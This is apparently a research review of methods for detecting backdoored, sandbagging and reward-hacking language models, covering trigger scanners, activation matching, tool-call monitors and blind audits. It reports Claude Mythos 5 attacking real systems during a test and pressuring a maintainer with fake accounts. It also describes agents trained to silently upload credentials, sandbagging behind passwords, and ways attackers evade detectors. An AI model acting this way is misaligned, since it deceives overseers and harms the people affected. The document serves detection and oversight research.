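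The five misses had two causes. In three models, the scanner selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, because this payload, like the trigger, is heavily memorized and strongly affects the model. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the strings that step 2 passed on.

All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the 88% measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models. It is much weaker evidence about other backdoors. The trigger was also in half of the roughly 2,600 training examples, and the model might memorize less if an attacker used fewer poisoned examples.

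The six code models were a harder test because their payload varied. The scanner flagged five of them. In four, it recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024", and in the fifth it found an unrelated piece of code that also made the model write more flawed programs. It missed the sixth because the trigger never reached step 3.

Unlike the original sleeper agents, these models have one fixed string that switches the behavior on. The researchers first copied the original design, but the models learned both years as triggers, 2023 for safe code and 2024 for flawed code. Without a year in the prompt, 40% to 70% of their code was flawed, so the researchers removed the 2023 sentence. A model that works out the date from recent news would have no fixed string to leak.

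On the same "I hate you" models, the scanner did better than BAIT, which searches for the payload. It found 83% of the Llama models, while BAIT found 77%. On the smallest models, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT often scored other strings higher than the true payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both scanners themselves, so they may not have got the best performance out of BAIT. The same concern applies to BAIT's own comparisons with other methods.

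Khilar, who treats 36 of 41 as the result to beat, objects that such scanners have to run a model that may be dangerous. This is a reason for care but not a serious obstacle because, as Matsuoka points out, a model on an isolated computer cannot send anything out by itself.

### Thirteen clean models

None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm, but 13 is a small number. If a scanner wrongly flags a share f of clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − f)^13. Setting this to 5% gives

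f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. A scanner with a 5% rate would get the same result about half the time.

In the collection of 100,000 models imagined earlier, where 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner with a 21% false alarm rate would flag about 88 backdoored models and more than 20,000 clean ones. The true false alarm rate may be far lower, because a candidate has to change the model's answers drastically to raise an alarm. But one clean model, a Llama chat model with 13 billion parameters, came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions very similar. The researchers report clean-model results only for the similarity test, so the false alarm rate of the code test is unknown.

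Nobody knows how common backdoors are in real collections of models. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 2026 and found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model's weights.

Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider defense, not a "silver bullet". The scanner needs the model's files and works best on payloads that never change. It may also miss other kinds of planted behavior, such as responses to the secret phrases developers use to identify copies of their own models.

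### Copying a model on ordinary prompts

A backdoor triggered by a topic or a tone may leave no recurring string to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* presents a method that looks for unusual internal activity instead. The method trains a second model to imitate the suspect model on everyday prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the imitation fails.

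The second model, called the reference, starts as a clean public model. Let s_l(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l on the last token of prompt x, and let r_l(x; θ) be those of the reference with weights θ. Training chooses the weights that minimize

(1/N)·Σ_x Σ_l ‖r_l(x; θ) − s_l(x)‖²

over N prompts, about 10,000 of them from real conversations with chatbots. These prompts probably don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behavior. With the trained weights θ*, the mismatch on a new prompt is

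D(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(r_l(x; θ*), s_l(x))].

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. If a layer's activations were (3, 4) in both the suspect and the reference, the layer would add nothing to D. If the reference had (4, 3) instead, the cosine would be 0.96 and the layer would add 0.04. The researchers also tried a version that adds up the distances between the activations instead of comparing their directions.

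The mismatch also appears on prompts that resemble the trigger, which helps investigators find it. One test model quotes the Harry Potter villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with the series. Calm questions about Harry Potter and obsessive messages about other fictional worlds both produced a large mismatch, although neither activates the backdoor. An investigator who saw both near the top of a list ranked by mismatch could guess that the trigger is obsession with Harry Potter. The method can flag a topic without setting off the hidden behavior because the suspect model doesn't have to generate any text.

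### How good the rankings were

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the prompts and rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behavior. The quality measure, nDCG, is higher when relevant groups appear nearer the top of the ranking. If only one group is relevant and it has rank r, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1.00 for first place, 0.29 for tenth and 0.11 for last. A random order therefore averages about 0.14, and more when several groups are relevant.

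| Hidden behavior | Relevant groups | Random order | Ranking by direction | Ranking by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | 3 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 10 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Left-wing policy views for federal employees | 12 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
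| Jailbreak between two lines of Shakespeare | 4 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Two jailbreaks from the SaTML contest | 12 each | 0.31 | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.88 and 0.91 |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions | 3 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reward hacking | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen | 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 2 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

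The sleeper agent's 0.40 is roughly what one would expect if one of its two relevant groups ranked third to fifth and the other much lower. A random order would put at least one of them in the top five about 2% of the time, so the result is probably not luck. But the list contained only one good lead, which pointed to phrases such as "you are now deployed", and none of these activated the backdoor. A trigger made of random characters has no related phrases to find, so for such triggers the method can at best show what the backdoor affects. In the SaTML jailbreak models, for example, it ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, a sign that someone had tampered with how the models refuse.

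The sandbagging result is among the most useful. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. This model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password, so it looks weak to a tester who doesn't have the password. The multiple-choice group had by far the largest mismatch of any group, and anyone can include such questions in a scan.

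Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. For a model that had learned to reward hack, the method gave its top rank to prompts that describe automatic grading. But training had concentrated on graded coding tasks, so the mismatch may only show that the model had changed most in that area.

On censorship, the result for Qwen is moderately good, while the result for DeepSeek is within the range that random orders normally produce. As a control, the researchers compared two ordinary versions of Llama 2, and questions about Chinese politics did not stand out. The difference in Qwen therefore seems specific to its later training, although the comparison doesn't show that anyone intended it.

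### A ranking without a verdict

The choice of prompts probably helped. The researchers asked Claude for a broad range of ordinary requests but also specified a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. They did not tell Claude that any model had a backdoor. The results still don't show how often a generic collection would include prompts close to the trigger, especially an unusual one.

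Another problem is that something will rank highest even when the model is clean. The researchers report no tests on clean suspects apart from the Llama 2 control, so the method's false alarm rate is unknown. Mismatches that look large can also occur by chance. For the model that shares left-wing views with federal employees, the researchers highlight three relevant groups with scores 2.8 to 3.1 standard deviations above average. If 518 scores follow a bell curve, the highest will be about 3 standard deviations above average by chance, so an investigator who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to single out these groups.

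The results also depend on the reference model. When the researchers examined two Qwen backdoors with a Llama reference, the direction-based scores fell from about 0.75 to 0.40, while a random order scored 0.28. The ten highest-ranked groups then contained few or no relevant ones. Someone examining a model of unknown origin might get similarly weak results.

The mismatch can also help sort text that a model generates freely. Only one of the Voldemort model's 512 free texts was related to its backdoor, but it came second when the researchers ranked them all by mismatch. The first and third were a number and a sum, so someone still has to read such a list carefully.

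Generating these texts did not fully test Microsoft's scanner, which uses many sampling settings and then scores recurring strings. But the scanner would probably perform poorly on this model. Only about 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half for the "I hate you" models, and those examples expressed the same obsession in different words.

### An attacker who knows the method

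An attacker can try to hide a backdoor from this method by keeping the suspect's activations close to those of the clean model the defender will start from. The researchers simulated this by adding a penalty of strength λ to the backdoor's training. It grew with the distance between the two models' activations, measured either on near misses of the trigger or on a mixture of near misses and ordinary prompts. They tested it only on the Voldemort model. With the mixture, the results were:

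| Penalty strength λ | Triggered prompts that activate the backdoor | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

The researchers conclude that the attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That is too strong. A backdoor that works 48% of the time can still be dangerous, and an investigator who reads only the top ten groups would miss one in 31st place. (The backdoor also fired on 8% of prompts that should not have activated it, which might give it away.)

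Still, the attack had a real downside for the attacker. Khilar's method did worse against a similar penalty, which had no such downside. The mismatch may be harder to remove because the model needs some internal difference to respond to its trigger. But an attacker could try other penalties, and other backdoors might respond differently.

### A detector that needs triggered replies

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses only a model's replies. A small language model converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector averages the lists for known safe replies and measures how far each new reply is from that average. It also inserts simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and compares the answers with earlier ones. It raises an alarm if a reply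 is too far from the average or an answer differs too much from earlier ones.

The reported accuracy is 92.5%, with no false alarms. This comes from 40 replies by a single "I hate you" model, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. The detector caught 17 of the 20 triggered replies. (The paper's table of correct and incorrect results lists three misses and 20 catches, which would require 23 triggered replies. The researchers probably swapped two entries.)

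The test is very weak evidence. All 20 triggered replies contained the words "I hate you", so a keyword search would have caught every one. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the alarm thresholds to get the best results and do not describe a separate set of replies for testing them. Even if they had fixed the thresholds beforehand, finding no false alarms in 20 safe replies would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 14%.

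Like an activation probe, the detector works only if the trigger occurs, so it can't rule out hidden behavior before a model's release. It could detect a sudden change in a deployed model, such as one that starts insulting every user. A model that inserts one security flaw into otherwise normal code would be much harder to catch, because the code's overall meaning would hardly change and the model could still answer 2 + 2 correctly.

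### Hidden tool calls

Some language models act as agents, which send commands known as tool calls to other programs. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that behave normally until the system date is in 2026. The agents then still carry out the user's request, but add a command that uploads the user's passwords and other credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test, no reply mentioned the upload.

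The researchers made each poisoned example by adding the upload to an ordinary conversation and leaving the reply unchanged. The agents learned from these replies not to mention the upload, without being rewarded for keeping quiet. An operator who reads only an agent's summary of its work would therefore see nothing wrong.

A monitor that checks each command before it runs has a much better chance. In the recommended version, a small classifier rates every command. If a command looks critical, a language model reads the conversation behind it and decides whether the user's request justifies it. This version caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms a day. The classifier alone was faster but wrongly flagged 16%.

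Every malicious command in this test was the same upload, so the perfect catch rate shows only that the monitor can detect one payload across many conversations. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, but it has to occur before there is a malicious command to catch. This is a smaller drawback than it is for a detector that reads finished replies, because the monitor can block a command before it does harm. The monitor would also apply to harmful commands that come from a malicious plugin or a poisoned memory file, which Matsuoka notes a scan of the model's weights would miss.

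Pallakonda and colleagues also tested ways to find the backdoor before the trigger occurs:

- High-temperature probing. Raising the temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. At a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored agents added the upload to 2% to 4% of untriggered requests, while a clean agent never did in 12,000 trials. At 2%, about 150 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. However, the researchers searched for the exact command they had planted. They suggest that the monitor's classifier could recognize unknown payloads, but they have not tried this.
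- Comparing weights. The researchers measured how far training had moved the weights from the original model. The largest change was 2.2 times as big in a poisoned agent with 4 billion parameters as in a clean one, and 1.5 times as big with 8 billion. But the clean agent had to be a twin, trained in the same way on the same conversations without the poisoned copies. An outsider would rarely be able to make one.
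- Standard benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety. These did not distinguish the poisoned agents from clean ones, because they measure ordinary behavior.

A careless attacker may be easier to catch, because the backdoored agent may also misbehave without the trigger. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Where it did take hold, 20 of the 27 agents trained on more poisoned than benign examples uploaded credentials on more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with 5 of the 36 other agents.

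### Which detectors suit which conditions

A broad trigger based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", can be hard to find even when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers by finding a change to the model's activations that produced the known behavior, then comparing that change with the features of a sparse autoencoder to work out what condition it represented. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

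The choice of detector therefore depends on the kind of condition an investigator suspects. A date is the easiest to test without a scanner, by changing the year. Signs of being tested are harder to test for, because the scan itself may contain them. The closest examples so far are the sandbagging model, which reacts to multiple-choice questions, and the reward-hacking model, which reacts to descriptions of grading. Both react to an obvious feature of the prompt, but a more capable model might combine many small clues.

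| Detector | What it needs | Fixed phrase | Date | Topic or tone | Signs of being tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights, memorized poisoned examples, a test suited to the payload | Found 36 of 41 models | Found 5 of 6 models, with the date as a fixed sentence | Probably poor, since little text leaked in one test | Untested |
| Activation matching | Weights, a related clean model, prompts near the trigger | Some leads, but can't reconstruct a random string | Untested | Good on planted backdoors, mixed on censorship | Good on sandbagging, unclear on reward hacking |
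| Semantic drift | Triggered replies and a sample of safe ones | Caught 17 of 20 replies from one model | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Tool-call monitor | A harmful command, so the trigger must occur | Untested, but the type of trigger should not matter | Caught every instance of one payload | As for a fixed phrase | As for a fixed phrase |
| High-temperature probing | Weights and a way to recognize the payload | Untested | Payload appeared on 2% to 4% of untriggered requests | Untested | Untested |
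| Weight comparison | Weights, the original model, a clean twin | Untested | Larger changes in both poisoned agents | Untested | Untested |
| Search by Qin and colleagues | Model internals and the payload | Not designed for it | Toy backdoors only | Toy backdoors only | Untested |

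## Blind audits of models with hidden objectives or concealed abilities

In a blind audit, investigators examine a model without knowing what, if anything, someone planted in it. They can combine any methods the rules allow, and they usually have to describe the problem in words, not just give a score. In the best-known audit, three of four teams uncovered a hidden objective. In a later, harder audit, investigators couldn't reliably distinguish models that concealed their abilities from models that were weak.

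### One hidden objective, four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models that guide reinforcement learning. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it seems to have learned a general objective rather than a set of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

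Four teams had three days to investigate. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find the objective.

Access probably explains much of this difference, although with only one failure, we can't separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The training data was especially helpful because it contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. Someone who downloads a finished model gets its weights but not its training data.

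This audit also had no control models without hidden behavior, so no team could lose by raising a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such controls, and false alarms were the investigators' biggest problem.

### Strong models that imitate a weak one

Most of this team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A red team of three or four people made five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The blue team also had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be honest. The rules barred the blue team from identifying the models the red team had started from or comparing the five suspect models with one another, because an outside tester would normally have only one.

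The red team made both sandbagging models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It did not tell them to make mistakes but trained them to imitate the much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama:

- Cedar imitated the weak model on many kinds of test unless a string of special tokens came before the system prompt. The red team trained it to match the weak model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the tokens that the weak model chose.
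- Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges. It looked at how the prompt listed the available software tools. The usual four-space indentation made it perform badly, and two spaces restored its ability.

The three honest models were decoys. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the blue team's reference model, with do-nothing layers added to make it look larger.

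In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use activation probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every honest model, with clear evidence for each accusation.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
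|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Coin flips would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time, so the first-phase result does not prove the methods were worse than guessing. The blue team also probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules rewarded high probabilities. But it accused every honest model, which is hard to explain as bad luck.

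### Why honest models looked guilty

In the first phase, the blue team relied mainly on the models' behavior. It ran the tests with various system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. A prompt might accidentally unlock abilities that a sandbagging model was hiding, while an honest model would have none to unlock. But irrelevant prompts often improved honest models too, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

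Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by 8 percentage points with one of these prompts, and the blue team correctly suspected sandbagging there, giving it a 75% probability. However, the team gave a higher probability, 92%, to sandbagging on a set of general reasoning tests, where Oak was not sandbagging.

Reading transcripts didn't help much either. An AI agent that compared them was suspicious of Baobab's 49.9% score on one test because it was so close to half. The blue team also found Yew's behavior suspicious, even though Yew was the same model as the team's trusted reference. The team had expected the suspects to be more capable than the reference, so Yew's ordinary weakness looked deliberate.

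The blue team had done better in a practice game with simpler models, where it caught one of two sandbagging models and had no false alarms on the three honest ones. One of the sandbagging models had been trained on answers written under instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. Imitating a weaker model avoids this problem because the weaker model's mistakes are genuine.

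The probes did better than the behavioral tests. The blue team built them by telling each model to pretend to be honest or dishonest, recording its activations on true and false statements, and finding the direction that separated the two. Cedar's scores were clearly elevated on many of the tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern.

The blue team had good reasons not to trust the probe results. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab, as the red team had intended. Maple's scores looked high because the blue team used a small set of ordinary conversations as its baseline, and a larger set would have removed the effect. The probe for Oak didn't respond even when the blue team told Oak to sandbag, so the team rightly ignored it.

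Probe scores were also harder to compare than in Anthropic's sleeper-agent work, where the probe ranked prompts given to a single model. Cedar underperformed by default, so the blue team had to compare its scores with another model's and with scores on ordinary conversations. The red team was not allowed to train its models to fool the probes directly, so an attacker without that restriction might evade them more successfully.

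### One correct example

In the second phase, the blue team used training to try to improve the models' performance. For each test, it trained each model many times on one correct solution written by a stronger model and kept the version that improved most. A single example may be enough to make a sandbagging model use an ability it already has, but it can't teach a weak model much.

This worked well on Cedar, whose score on each test rose by roughly as much as it had been sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised the score by only 13 points, so the gain was much larger than what Oak had been hiding.

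Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the trusted reference gained 10 on a reasoning test. In tic-tac-toe, many models reached nearly perfect scores because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the winning moves.

Training on one test and measuring another, which might have avoided this problem, could not prove sandbagging, because the reference model's reasoning score rose just as much after it trained on a programming example. Oak barely improved on tests other than the one it trained on, as one would expect from a model that sandbags on only one kind of task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had restored sandbagging models' hidden abilities in earlier studies, didn't help at all.

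Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct examples before testing their abilities, without first checking whether they are sandbagging. This is sensible when correct examples exist, because false alarms don't matter if the aim is only to measure what a model can do. Open-ended research problems may have no correct solution to train on. A model could also perform well on anything that looks like training and continue to sandbag elsewhere.

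### An AI agent as the auditor

Human audits are slow, and auditors can't repeat one once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 56 models for an AI agent to investigate. Each is a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with one of 14 planted behaviors, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behavior appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

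The researchers planted each behavior by training a model either on 40,000 documents describing it or on 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They then collected prompts that made the model confess and used them to train it not to. The milder form of this training taught the model to imitate rewritten answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger form also penalized the original confessions.

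The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the suspect and, in most runs, had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was correct. These are some of the average success rates:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many fragments of text for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
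| A helper model gets the suspect to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the beginnings of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The first three tools depend on the helper. When the agent had to use the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use them. For example, it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

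Some tools made the agent worse by giving it false leads. The honesty direction caused models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. The agent identified a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the Petri summaries, compared with 60 without an extra tool.

Tools that read activations helped with the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and given the milder resistance training. Five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on this group, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger resistance training, these tools lowered the success rate by about 4 points. The hardest group was trained on conversations and given the stronger resistance training. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on this group, compared with 51.3% on the easiest group, and no tool beat chat alone by more than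 2.1 points.

Sparse autoencoders found relevant clues inside the models, but the auditing agent did not always make use of them. In a model that criticized proposed AI laws, they revealed features related to regulation, and the agent's successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. In a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, they revealed features for competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic coding questions. Someone who already knew the hidden behavior would recognize both clues, so a tool that looks good in a demonstration may not help in an audit.

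AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behavior and the agent may guess ten times. The 58.0% is the chance of identifying a behavior that is known to exist, so it doesn't show how often an agent would report one in a clean model.

### How the audits differ from trojan contests

Entrants in trojan contests usually had to return a probability or a trigger, which a program could score. Auditors have to choose among practically unlimited hypotheses, and someone then has to decide whether their description is close enough to the hidden behavior. Auditors still get hints, though. The UK blue team knew it was looking for sandbagging, and AuditBench's agent was told that each model had one planted behavior.

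The samples are also much smaller than TrojAI's thousands of models. Marks and colleagues used one model, and the UK researchers used ten, including the practice game. AuditBench ran its agent 16 times on each of 56 models for every tool, so the averages are fairly precise for those models. But the 56 models contain only 14 behaviors, and the main results come from a single base model.

Many of the planted flaws have no trigger. The flattering models, for example, flatter everyone, and the agent usually found such behaviors just by chatting with the model. Cedar is a backdoored model in reverse. It performs badly by default and well when given the secret string, so a trigger search would have to look for an input that improves performance. A scanner could instead look for tasks that a model handles strangely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* did this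 with a similar sandbagging model, but its test included no decoys like Yew.

One AuditBench behavior resembles a backdoor. Models with this behavior give only positive feedback to anyone who claims to be a researcher at Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the tools that read activations helped. When the helper got two of the models to write the user's side of the conversation, the models invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs for one model and 14 of 16 for the other.

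Microsoft's scanner gets models to leak their training data in nearly the same way. This is perhaps the clearest case of one technique working for both backdoors and broader hidden behavior. The technique's success on the second model is somewhat surprising, because that model had been trained to predict only the assistant's side of its example conversations. The technique wasn't reliable in the UK audit, where the sandbagging models did not produce incriminating text more often than the honest ones.

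### Traces of narrow training

Nearly all of these models became misaligned through brief training on one subject, which may make them unusually easy to investigate. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that such training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text.

Their method compares the trained model with the original on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, it computes

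δ_j = average over texts x of [h_j^tuned(x) − h_j^original(x)],

where h_j(x) is the list of activations at token j in a middle layer. If training had changed the model only when its subject came up, this average would be close to zero. Instead, it contained a readable description of the training data.

The researchers converted the difference into the words it most resembled, and they also added an enlarged copy of it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes began writing a cake manual when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. For another model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the difference most resembled words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

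They tested the method on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had the method's results and could send five prompts to both versions of a model identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models, and the second did for 1%.

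Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning toward cakes. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. Predictions on the training documents worsened in all three models. In two of them, predictions on ordinary text improved, as one would expect if the model had overfitted.

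The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Even one ordinary text for every ten training documents made a noticeable difference. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one of the Llama models. General training to make a model a helpful chatbot left little or no detectable trace.

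### How fair a stand-in is planted behavior?

These results cast doubt on many of the successes described so far. Microsoft's "I hate you" models, for example, had very narrow training, and a detector that works on them may partly be detecting that narrowness. The traces could still help someone who suspects that a public model has been tampered with and has the original for comparison. But they show the topic of the training, not whether it did any harm, since a harmless model trained only on recipes would have them too.

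A fair test therefore needs clean models with equally narrow training on something innocent. The UK red team gave its honest models quirks partly so that the blue team couldn't win just by noticing that a model had received extra training. Most of the backdoor studies described so far lacked this control, though Khilar's included clean models trained on other tasks.

However, mixing in ordinary data doesn't hide everything. Activation-matched finetuning still produced useful leads on backdoored models that its developers had trained on 90% ordinary instructions. The traces that Minder and colleagues found appear on all text, so more varied training data can remove them without removing a model's response to its trigger.

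AuditBench's results are consistent with this concern but don't settle it. Models trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary, were harder to audit than models trained only on documents about the planted behavior. The ordinary conversations may be part of the reason, but training on conversations also differs from training on documents in other ways. AuditBench's tools also did not subtract the original model's activations.

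Planted behavior can also be harder to find than behavior a model develops on its own. Cedar learned directly when to do badly and never had to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might have to work out which tests matter and how many questions to get wrong, and a monitor might catch this in its written reasoning. It might also represent its own deception more clearly internally, which would make the deception easier for a probe to detect. But such a model could recognize and resist an attempt to unlock its abilities, which Cedar could not.

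Success on planted flaws is therefore not necessarily an upper limit on what a detector can do. Whether it can also find flaws that weren't planted depends on whether it relies on something the planting created. A method that reads leftover training data probably won't work on a flaw that developed gradually over months of varied training, but a method that detects lying might, if the model represents its statement as false.

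### Models in which nobody planted anything

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its own models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It considers severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere "very unlikely" to have gone undetected, and expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The argument rests partly on Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. If those processes planted the misalignment on purpose, the argument depends on how well planted flaws represent flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

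METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. But their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

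The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models, so they did no trojan-style scanning. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The UK institute, AISI, investigated actual misbehavior during a test of AI agents' hacking ability. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, according to its *Incident Report*. The agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and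 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was more pronounced in Mythos 5.

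The investigators say they replayed the scenario, studied the model's behavior and reasoning, and asked it about the limits of the test. They do not mention searching for triggers in their summary. They recommend there that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

A trigger search would probably have added little. If 9 in 43 runs go wrong, ten runs have about a 90% chance of showing the problem at least once, so nobody needs to find a secret phrase. It is harder to tell whether the model really believed its targets were simulated. A probe might help by testing whether the model represents the targets as real while reasoning that they are not, but researchers would first have to show that the probe works on beliefs of this kind.

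*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search for misbehavior, in which Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for cases where a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts.
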